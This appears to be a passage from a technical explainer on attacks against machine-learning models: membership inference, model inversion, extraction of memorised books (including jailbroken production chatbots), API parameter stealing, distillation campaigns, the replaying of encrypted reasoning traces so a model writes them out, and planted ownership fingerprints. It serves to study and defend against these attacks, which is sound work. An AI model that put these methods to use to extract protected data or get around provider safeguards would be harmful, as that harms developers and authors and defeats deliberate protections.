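Average accuracy is a poor measure of a privacy attack. Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random on everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time on every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but the second is useless, while the first completely destroys some people's privacy. AUC has the same weakness, because it averages over false-positive rates far too high for a real attacker.

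Carlini and colleagues evaluate membership inference attacks by fixing a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, and reporting the true-positive rate, the share of training examples that the attack correctly identifies. On CIFAR-10, with 256 shadow models, their attack, LiRA, identified 8.4% of the training examples at that rate, while Shokri's attack identified 0.3%. Their average accuracies were much closer, at 63.8% and 59.6%.

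A low false-positive rate matters most when members are rare. Suppose an attacker has 100,000 invoices, of which 1,000 were in the training set. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker would wrongly flag about 99 invoices. An attack that finds 8.4% of members would also correctly flag 84, so almost half of the flagged invoices would be members. An attack that finds 0.3% of members would correctly flag only three.

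### Disputed results on language models

Several papers reported that membership inference worked well on large language models, with an AUC of about 0.8. The researchers usually didn't know exactly what was in the training data, so they treated texts from before the model's training cutoff as members and texts from after it as non-members. The two groups also differed in content, because newer texts mention newer events, names and products.

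Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how serious this flaw was by reliably separating members from non-members in published tests with simple methods that did not use the model. The reported success could therefore have come entirely from differences between the texts. When other researchers drew both groups from the same source, the attacks often did little better than guessing.

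That left open whether language models resist membership inference or the attacks were too weak, since most of them avoided training shadow models, which takes a lot of compute. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by running LiRA at a much larger scale. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on random subsets of a collection of web text, so members and non-members differed only by chance. Each attack used 128 shadow models.

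When the target model had trained once on each text, with the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 depending on the model's size. Repeating the training data made models more vulnerable. For one small model, the AUC was 0.620 after a single pass through its data and 0.744 after two passes through half as much data. For a larger model, it reached 0.797 after ten passes.

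In one test, Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in the training data. Of these, 713 were in it, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. LiRA did better than chance, but because 29% of its most confident answers were wrong, it would be a weak basis for accusing a developer of using someone's text.

The models were small by current standards, and nobody outside a large laboratory could train 128 copies of a leading model to attack it. Membership inference therefore looks like a modest threat to pretraining data. Fine-tuning data may be more exposed, because developers often make several passes through a small dataset.

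### Model inversion

Model inversion reconstructs typical inputs instead of testing a record that the attacker already has. Matt Fredrikson and colleagues demonstrated it on face recognition in 2015. The attacker knows a person's name, which is one of the labels the model can output, and searches for the image that the model assigns to that name most confidently:

maximise over x: probability that f(x; w) gives to the chosen name

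The search follows the gradient with respect to the input, as adversarial example attacks do, but it doesn't have to stay close to any starting picture. Fredrikson's team recovered blurry faces that people could often match to the right person.

Inversion produces a typical member of the class, not one of the training photographs. It therefore reveals most when a class consists of a single person, whereas a reconstructed "truck" would expose nobody. The search can also end at a meaningless image, since Salvatore and colleagues found that a network confidently assigns many such images to a class. Later attacks deal with this by searching only among images that a separate image generator can produce, but some of the realistic detail may then come from the generator and not from the target's training data.

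### Extracting memorised text

A language model can reproduce passages of its training data word for word. Getting it to do so is called training-data extraction, as distinct from extraction of the model itself. Researchers usually take 100 tokens from a known training text, give the model the first 50, and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. With access to the probabilities, they can calculate how likely this is:

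p = P(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × P(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × P(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

A product of 50 probabilities is usually very small. Even if the model gave every correct token a probability of 90%, p would be only about 0.5%.

Reproducing a text does not always prove that the model memorised it, because some text is easy to predict or already implied by the prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) repeated a published procedure that had "extracted" a famous quotation by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. It worked equally well on a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model was trained. A sound test must therefore also include text that the model cannot have trained on.

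Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) included such controls in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that spread through file-sharing and that several developers used for training. They calculated p for 100-token passages starting every ten characters in each book, and counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%. In books published after the models' training, only copyright notices and popular quotations passed this threshold.

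Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception, though the amount it had memorised varied enormously between books. On average, it had memorised only about 0.6% of passages from Books3, but the extracted passages covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta. Given just the first few words of *Harry Potter*, the model regenerated the whole book almost perfectly.

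Longer prompts can also recover more memorised text. Passages extracted from Llama 3.1 70B covered 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50 tokens of context and nearly 80% with 800 tokens. A model may therefore have memorised a text even if an attempt to extract it fails.

Commercial systems are harder to test because outsiders usually cannot see the model's output probabilities and the developers add refusals and filters. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four such systems the opening of a book and repeatedly asked for more. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and in the right order. Their best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were as follows.

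| Model | Share of the book recovered | Jailbreak needed | API cost, excluding any jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank them. They also come from an unusually well-memorised book, and most of the other runs recovered 10% or less. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, and recovered nothing. They ran the experiments in August and September 2025, so the results don't show how well newer models resist extraction.

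Extraction and membership inference seem to pick up different things. Hayes and colleagues checked whether they could extract any of the 713 members that LiRA had correctly identified. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of being extracted. A model can fit a text slightly too well, which is enough for membership inference, and still be very unlikely to reproduce it.

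### Removing duplicates and filtering outputs

Famous books are easy to extract partly because so many copies and quotations of them exist online. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites findings that memorisation increases with a model's size and with the number of times a text appears in its training data. Developers therefore remove duplicates before training, which lowers the risk but does not eliminate it, because software can miss slightly different copies. The same paper describes early attacks that also recovered rare and sensitive passages.

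An output filter compares what the model writes with protected text and blocks close matches. Such filters limited only some of Ahmed and colleagues' extraction runs. Gemini's API sometimes returned nothing and pointed to a notice about reciting copyrighted material, until the researchers changed their settings. GPT-4.1 always refused to continue at some point, which for *Harry Potter* was the end of the first chapter, but it sometimes accepted an identical request later. Filters also leave the memorised text in the model's weights, so they offer no protection once a developer publishes the weights.

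### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means the two datasets produce nearly the same distribution of models, so nobody can learn much about the record from the trained model. The term δ is a small allowance for cases where the bound set by ε fails.

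This gives a limit on membership inference. Let S be all the models that would lead an attacker to say "member". If the record was in the data, the probability of landing in S is his true-positive rate, and if it wasn't, the probability is his false-positive rate. So

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ

Under differential privacy with ε = 2 and a negligible δ, the fraction of members an attacker can identify is at most e^ε, or about 7.39, times the false-positive rate. That is about 7.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 0.74% at 0.1%, compared with the 8.4% that LiRA achieved on an unprotected image classifier. The limit holds even if the attacker has the weights and unlimited computing power. It is much looser at high false-positive rates. At 10%, an attacker could identify up to 74% of members.

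Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing the training step. They calculate the gradient for each example separately, scale down any gradient that exceeds a fixed size, add all the gradients together, and add random noise to the total. The scaling limits the influence of any one example, and the noise hides the influence that remains. Large batches help because the same noise is spread over more examples.

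Google's VaultGemma, with 1 billion parameters, was the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start when it was released in 2025. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, report training it with batches of about 518,000 sequences and a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. They tested roughly a million training passages and detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model had shown some.

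VaultGemma performed much worse than the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. It scored 11.24 against 39.75 on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, and 51.78 against 71.34 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Gemma 3 has a newer design, so the privacy protection may not account for the whole gap. Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

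The differential privacy guarantee covers single sequences of 1,024 tokens, not people or documents. If the same text appears in two sequences, the effective ε for that text doubles to 4, and the limit on an attack's true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate rises from 7.4% to about 55%. Removing duplicates is therefore still important even with differential privacy.

A developer could apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning, which takes much less computation than applying it throughout training. This would protect the other firms' invoices used to fine-tune the invoice reader, but not any personal information the model had already memorised from the web.

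## Copying a model through its API

An attacker who copies a model through its API may want its parameters (weights) or only its behaviour. To copy the behaviour, the attacker trains another model to give similar answers, and that model's weights can be completely different. Researchers have recovered every parameter of some small classifiers, but only one layer of a commercial language model. The accusations that AI companies and governments made in 2026 concern copied behaviour.

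### Solving for the parameters

The easiest target is logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability. With n inputs it has n weights and a constant b, and the probability p that it returns satisfies

log( p / (1 − p) ) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The attacker chooses the inputs and the API returns the probability p, so each query to a logistic regression model gives one linear equation in n + 1 unknowns, the n weights and the bias b. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that n + 1 random queries are almost always enough to solve for all of them. For example, an attacker can recover a whole classifier with two inputs in three queries. Suppose it returns 0.731 for the input (0, 0). The log of 0.731/0.269 is 1, so b = 1. It returns 0.953 for (1, 0), where the log is 3, so w₁ = 3 − 1 = 2. It returns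 0.119 for (0, 1), where the log is −2, so w₂ = −2 − 1 = −3.

Tramèr and colleagues tried this on Amazon's machine learning service, using models they had trained in their own accounts. Copying one model took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and copying another took 1,485 queries. Both copies matched the originals on every input tested. The 650 queries would have cost about 33 cents at Google's minimum price at the time, $0.50 per 1,000 queries.

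A decision tree puts each input through a series of tests, so an attacker can't copy it by solving equations. But if the API returns a precise probability, that probability usually identifies the path the input took through the tree. The attacker changes one input value at a time and watches for the probability to change, which exposes the tests one by one. Copying two trees on a service called BigML took 1,150 and 4,013 queries.

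Returning only the label slows an attacker down but doesn't stop him. For several kinds of model, Tramèr and colleagues still built copies that agreed with the target on more than 99% of possible inputs, though they needed up to 100 times as many queries. An attacker might want such a copy to avoid paying for further queries or to help with other attacks. A copied spam filter, for example, gives him white-box access to something very close to the real one.

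### Finding the width of a language model

Later researchers extended parameter extraction to deeper networks by changing the input slightly and measuring how the output changed. This method fails for language models because their inputs are tokens, which can't be changed slightly. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) instead worked backward from the output and recovered the last layer.

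A language model's earlier layers reduce the whole prompt to a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix W to give a score for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary:

scores = W · g(prompt)

The model then converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. LLaMA 7B, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096.

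In a tiny model with three tokens and a width of two, each answer is a list of three scores. The model calculates all three from two numbers, so every answer lies on the same plane in three-dimensional space. Someone who collected enough answers could infer from this plane that the width is two. With a real model of width h, the attacker sends random prompts and stacks the score lists into a table. Once he has more than h lists, each new one is a combination of earlier ones, so the number of independent lists (the rank of the table) is h.

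In practice, rounding errors make every list look slightly independent. Carlini and colleagues therefore computed the table's singular values, which measure how much the lists vary in each direction, and looked for the point where the values drop sharply to almost zero. For Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with a width of 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 values. The method was right to within one on five of six open-weight models. It gave 757 for the sixth, GPT-2 Small, which has an official width of 768, and the researchers found that this model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

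The same calculation recovers W itself, up to multiplication by an unknown h-by-h matrix G. The outputs don't determine G, because a model with last layer W·G whose earlier layers produced G⁻¹·g(prompt) would give the same scores.

No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned the scores for all tokens. OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for the few most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the scores of up to 300 tokens. An attacker can add the same large bias to a few tokens to force them into the list of most likely ones, so that the API returns their log probabilities. Each log probability is the token's score minus a term shared by all tokens, so subtracting one from another gives the difference between the two scores. The attacker repeats this with other tokens, keeping one token as a fixed reference, to reconstruct the full list of scores.

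Researchers recovered the last layers of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for less than $20, and found that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. Finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo cost under $200, and they estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI approved the experiments beforehand, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Some of these changes make the APIs less useful to ordinary developers, who use biases and probabilities to restrict a model to a fixed set of answers or to measure its confidence.

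Only a small part of each model leaked. In LLaMA 7B, a 32,000 by 4,096 matrix holds about 131 million numbers, or 2% of the total. The width mainly helps a competitor guess the model's size. Anyone who wants a working copy of a large language model has to imitate its behaviour.

### What a student model learns from its teacher

In distillation, the model that produces the training data is the teacher and the model that learns from it is the student. In the simplest version, the developer sends the teacher many prompts and fine-tunes the student on the answers. For each answer, with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training minimises

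− Σ log q(yₜ)

where q(yₜ) is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token. The developer needs only the text of the answers, and can target a skill by choosing the prompts.

If the API also returns the teacher's probabilities p(v) for each possible token v, the student can learn from all of them:

− Σₜ Σᵥ p(v) · log q(v)

Suppose the teacher gives "overdue" a probability of 60%, "due" 30% and "paid" 10% as the next word after "This invoice is". A single answer contains only one of these words. The probabilities show the student how likely each word is, which it could otherwise estimate only by repeating the query many times.

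The teacher model can also score the student's attempts at a task, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This trains the student on its own answers instead of only training it to imitate the teacher's.

Reasoning traces are the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. The answer to a hard problem may be a single number that reveals almost nothing about the method, while the trace can contain thousands of tokens of working. OpenAI tested how much traces help by training two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's coding and defensive security work. One copy trained on the exact traces, and the other on what users normally see, which includes summaries of the reasoning. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the copy with exact traces usually did better after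 fine-tuning. After further training, it did better only when both copies could use the most computation tested, and with less computation it did worse. Exact traces therefore seem to help, but less than companies' efforts to hide them might suggest.

Some developers authorise customers to distil their models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI and others offer businesses tools for this. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, contrasts this with "adversarial" distillation, which often breaks the developer's terms of use. "Unauthorised" is a more neutral term. The Institute for Law & AI argues that calling it "theft" is inaccurate, since a distiller never obtains the weights or the source code, and that copyright doesn't cover what distillation copies.

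### The accusations of 2026

In February, Google reported a campaign that had sent more than 100,000 prompts to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that employees of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect outputs.

In the most detailed account published that month, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

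| Company | Exchanges | Skills targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It described proxy services that resell access through large networks of accounts, including one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours.

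On 8 September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused six companies (the same three plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies describe a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations", and premium subscriptions bought in bulk and shared among developers. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

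The campaign that OpenAI described on 30 September targeted reasoning traces, which OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls "protected reasoning". OpenAI's API sends the customer's software an encrypted copy of the trace, and the software sends it back with the next request, so that OpenAI doesn't have to store it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that the operators took an encrypted trace from one conversation, put it into another, and asked the model there to write it out. They didn't have to break the encryption, because OpenAI's system decrypted the trace for the model.

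On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI recorded 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* adds that OpenAI found related prompts from a cluster of over 15,000 users and had stopped the activity by 28 July. OpenAI attributed a core part of the cluster to people associated with Moonshot, but could not tell whether a single actor was behind all of it. The company did not say how many of the attempts worked.

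### What outsiders can check

Independent researchers have confirmed that the method works. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, a paper dated 10 August, reported tests on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In these tests, a weaker model wrote out in plain text the encrypted reasoning of a leading model from the same company. The attacks stopped working after the researchers told the companies about them.

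The public has mostly the accusers' word for who carried out the campaigns. Anthropic wrote that it attributed each campaign "with high confidence", using network addresses, request metadata that in some cases matched particular employees, and corroboration from unnamed industry partners. It said it was making the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome, but its post only describes the evidence and includes no logs or account records that an outsider could check. Anthropic also has a stake in the matter, because it is a competitor and cites the campaigns in support of export controls on chips.

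The agencies' advisory is independent confirmation only if they had sources beyond the companies' own records, and parts of it are hard to reconcile with known dates. Its list of models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after the first version of R1. DeepSeek updated both models later, which might explain some of the list, but not the dates given for the distillation. The advisory also lists GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot supposedly distilled, although OpenAI gives away that model's weights. These problems suggest that nobody checked the lists very carefully, but they don't show that the main accusation is false.

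China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory the next day as baseless. The ministry called distillation a neutral method used by companies worldwide, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). It also accused Washington of a double standard, because American developers have disclosed distilling Chinese models. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report appears in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Moonshot had already denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware.

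Even complete logs would show only that someone collected the outputs. It is harder to establish how much the outputs improved a model. *The distillation panic*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, argues that modern training has so many stages that the effect of any one teacher model is difficult to isolate. A developer might use one company's model to write a first batch of examples, train a small specialised model on them, and use that small model to process data for the final model.

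The volumes don't settle the question either. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 300 million tokens, and MiniMax's 13 million come to 26 billion. DeepSeek's total is tiny next to a pretraining set, but fine-tuning sets are much smaller, and a few hundred million well-chosen tokens could matter a great deal there. The student model's developer also needs its own computing power, as the Frontier Model Forum and Anthropic both acknowledge. A fair test would train the same model with and without the disputed data, and only the accused companies could run it. It is quite plausible that distillation helped some of these companies, but the agencies' claim that it is the core of the Chinese strategy goes well beyond the public evidence.

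### Defences and their cost to honest users

Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says fraudsters exploited most. Genuine applicants now have to prove more about themselves before they can start. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) describes this as a trade-off between preventing misuse and making products easy to access.

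Providers also look for suspicious traffic. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. Such a prompt is innocent on its own, but not when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. The agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for usage out of proportion to the subscription. Honest businesses can produce similar traffic. The invoice company sends the same instructions with each of thousands of documents, all for one narrow task, and might well reach its limit on the day it launches.

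Rate limits, which cap how much each account can send, do little against a campaign spread over many accounts. OpenAI's 16,000 requests came from more than 4,000 users, an average of fewer than four each over two days, and a limit that low would make the service unusable. The campaigns Anthropic described averaged roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also produce.

Hiding a model's reasoning removes the most informative training material, and OpenAI has recently made that reasoning much harder to extract. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published in November, reports an internal test with automated attackers that adapted to the defences. Attempts to recover the reasoning behind an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning behind the current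 request, OKdiario reports that the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Outsiders have yet to confirm these figures, and a 0.2% success rate would still yield 20 traces from 10,000 attempts.

Part of the improvement comes from tying each trace to the conversation that produced it. If someone edits an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed, even when an honest developer was only correcting a mistake. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects to hidden reasoning more generally. He argues that customers pay for those tokens and that a trace is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, so a customer who can't read it may not stop the agent in time.

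### Answers that make poor training data

A provider can also leave the text visible but make it less useful to a student. Yash Savani and colleagues proposed antidistillation sampling in 2025. Normally a model picks each token v according to its probability p(v). Their method picks it with a probability proportional to

p(v) · exp( λ · Δ(v) )

Δ(v) estimates how much harm token v would do to a student that trained on it, and λ sets how strongly this affects the choice. The provider doesn't have the real student, so it uses a stand-in model whose loss on some test task is L. A training step on token v moves the stand-in's weights in the direction that makes v more likely, which is the gradient of log q(v). The loss therefore changes roughly in proportion to

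Δ(v) = ∇L · ∇log q(v)

When Δ(v) is positive, learning from the token makes the student worse at the test task.

Suppose the teacher gives two possible tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and Δ is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. If λ is 1, the second token's probability rises to about 52%, so the teacher picks it more often than the first, even when answering honest users. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) criticises the leading methods, including this one, as impractical because they significantly weaken the teacher as well as the student. It proposes rewriting the finished reasoning instead, which can also leave a mark in any student trained on it.

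The agencies recommend a more selective version, in which providers subtly alter their answers only for suspected distillers. This spares most customers, but those the provider wrongly suspects get worse answers without knowing it, so they can't easily complain. The real distillers may notice, since the agencies also report that the Chinese companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

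### Which accounts belong to one customer

Almost all of these defences depend on knowing which accounts act together. An account that makes four ordinary requests in two days does not stand out, so the provider can detect the campaign only by examining thousands of accounts together. Banning accounts one at a time achieves little because the proxy service opens replacements. Anthropic connected DeepSeek's accounts through shared payment methods, identical usage patterns and coordinated timing. OpenAI now acts against a whole network once it has confirmed a violation, and its weekly actions have covered between thousands and tens of thousands of accounts, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

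An API key identifies an account, but the account holder may not be the person who wrote the prompt or the company that will use the answer. When a proxy resells access, one account can carry requests from a distiller, a student and a small business that couldn't buy access directly, so banning the account cuts off all three. The proxy's customers also can't see which model is answering and have to trust the reseller's claim that it is Claude.

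Distillers also spread their requests over several cloud platforms and model developers, so no single provider sees the whole pattern. The agencies therefore want companies to compare their records, and Anthropic and OpenAI already share technical indicators with other developers. Honest customers lose some privacy as a result, since a provider has to collect more information about who they are and may share some of it with its competitors. They also face a new risk of being misidentified. A provider could mistake two unrelated firms that use the same office network or payment agent for one customer, and cut off one of them for something the other did.

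## Watermarks and fingerprints that show where a model came from

The distillation accusations of 2026 rested mostly on account records. A developer can also check the suspect model itself for a provenance fingerprint, which may be natural or planted. A planted fingerprint is called an ownership watermark.

Someone can derive a new model from an existing one by fine-tuning it, quantising it, pruning it (removing some of its layers or units), or merging it with other models, usually by averaging their weights. In all these cases the new model inherits weights from the original. Distillation also derives one model from another, but it passes on only behaviour, so tests for inherited weights miss it.

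### Secret queries with agreed replies

Yossi Adi and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the owner of an image classifier plant a harmless backdoor in it. They trained a classifier to give randomly chosen labels to a secret set of abstract pictures. A suspect classifier that gives the same labels probably derives from the owner's.

Jiashu Xu and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in 2024 with Instructional Fingerprinting. The secret query asks the model to decrypt a meaningless string, and the agreed reply contains an invented decryption. The owner also trains the model to say that other random strings are just random, so that it doesn't give fingerprint replies to everyone (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, 2025).

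Suppose an unrelated model gives the agreed reply to any one query with probability q. The probability that it gives k or more agreed replies to n independent queries is

P = Σ C(n, i) · qⁱ · (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i queries out of n. If q is 1%, five or more matches in 20 queries occur by chance about 1.4 times in a million. Five matches are therefore strong evidence, even if the suspect model no longer gives the other 15 replies. But the result depends heavily on q. If q were 5%, five or more matches would occur by chance about 0.26% of the time, nearly 1,900 times as often. The owner needs to measure q on many unrelated models and set the threshold before testing the suspect.

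Each test also reveals some of the owner's secret queries to whoever hosts the suspect model. The host can then block those queries, so the owner needs many of them. In earlier work, Nasery's team reported planting 24,576 question-and-answer pairs in Llama 3.1 8B without making it worse at ordinary tasks. The questions sound natural, and the answers are unlikely but sensible.

Fine-tuning can erase these marks. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) fine-tuned three marked models on chat conversations. Instructional Fingerprinting lost all its planted replies in the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models and kept 40% in the 8-billion-parameter model. In a 20-query test, 40% would be eight matches, which is still overwhelming evidence. The many-key scheme lost all its planted replies in all three models. Some schemes, such as MergePrint, are designed to survive merging.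 Distillation normally doesn't pass on the replies to secret queries, because a distiller has no reason to send those queries to the teacher.

### Comparing the weights

If the suspect's weights are public, the owner can compare them with its own. Checking whether weights in the same position have similar values is easy to defeat, because each layer calculates a list of intermediate values, called hidden units, whose order is arbitrary. Someone can swap two units, along with all their connections, and move many weights to new positions without changing any output.

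HuRef, which Boyi Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, compares products of weight matrices instead. If a model multiplies its input by a matrix A and then by a matrix B, an attacker could disguise the weights by replacing A with A·R and B with R⁻¹·B, where R is an invertible matrix, but the product would still be A·B. HuRef gives a similarity score rather than a p-value. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes other disguises that HuRef misses.

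Zhu and colleagues used the arbitrary order of a model's hidden units to calculate a p-value. Standard training treats all hidden units alike and starts from random weights, so every order of the owner's units was equally likely. The tester measures the similarity between the owner's model and the suspect model, then shuffles the owner's units 99 times and measures the similarity each time. If the suspect is unrelated, the original order has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring highest. If the suspect is a fine-tuned copy, its units still resemble the owner's units in the same positions, so the original order scores highest.

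With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't go below 0.01. A faster version of the test pairs each of the owner's units with the most similar unit in the suspect model and checks whether the pairs are in the same order. If the models are unrelated, the order is random. With ten units, the chance that all of them keep their original positions is 1 in 3,628,800, and real layers have thousands of units.

The p-value is valid whatever data either model trained on, and it requires no trust in the suspect's developer. Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same design as Llama 7B. The faster version of the test gave negligible p-values for all 69 related pairs, even though one of the related models, Llemma, had trained on 750 billion more tokens than its base. Zhu and colleagues also trained two models on the same data, starting from different random weights, and the p-values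 were about what chance would produce.

An attacker can defeat this test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test, which uses two weight matrices that feed the same hidden units. Any shuffle has to apply to both matrices, or the model stops working. The tester pairs up the units of the two models, once with each matrix, and checks whether the two pairings agree. This test has no exact p-value, but its output behaved like one on 141 pairs of unrelated models and was almost zero for every related pair. It still worked when the researchers replaced a single layer with a newly trained one.

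Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compare the embeddings, the table that gives each token a list of n numbers. They find the rotation that best aligns one model's table with the other's, then measure how close that rotation is to a simple reordering of the n columns. The closeness, c, is n for a perfect match. Their approximate bound is

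p ≤ n! · exp( −c²/2 )

The factor n! corrects for choosing the best of all possible reorderings. For a model with n = 896, c must exceed about 102 to be significant. The researchers discarded the embeddings of such a model, gave it a different tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), and trained new embeddings from scratch. After 1.64 billion tokens, c was 94.5, which is not significant. By 3.28 billion, c was 179.6 and p had fallen to 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. The new embeddings lined up with the old ones because they had to work with the inherited layers.

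| Models compared | Relationship | p-value | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and Llemma 7B | Further training | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | Zhu and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B | Pruning | 10⁻⁶⁹¹⁸ | Zhang and Goldstein |
| Qwen1.5 1.8B and Qwen1.5 MoE | Upcycling (enlarging into a mixture of experts) | 10⁻³⁶¹⁰⁴⁹ | Zhang and Goldstein |
| Llama 2 7B and Amber | None | 0.36 | Zhu and colleagues |

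A mixture of experts (MoE) is a model whose layers contain several parallel sub-networks, only some of which run for each token.

With p-values this small, an error is much more likely to come from a mislabelled file or a programming mistake than from chance. The tests also can't show who copied whom, because they treat the two models the same way. And if two developers trained models from the same random starting weights, the tests would find the models related even if neither developer had copied the other.

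Adding noise to the weights doesn't hide the relationship between models well. When Zhang and Goldstein added noise as large as the embeddings to Llama 3.2 3B, HuRef's similarity fell from 1 to 0.707, while c stayed above 99% of its maximum. The noise also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 54.1% to 26.0%, about what guessing gives. Extensive fine-tuning is a bigger problem for some methods. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports clear drops in two weight-based similarity scores on some fine-tuned models.

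### Comparing what happens inside

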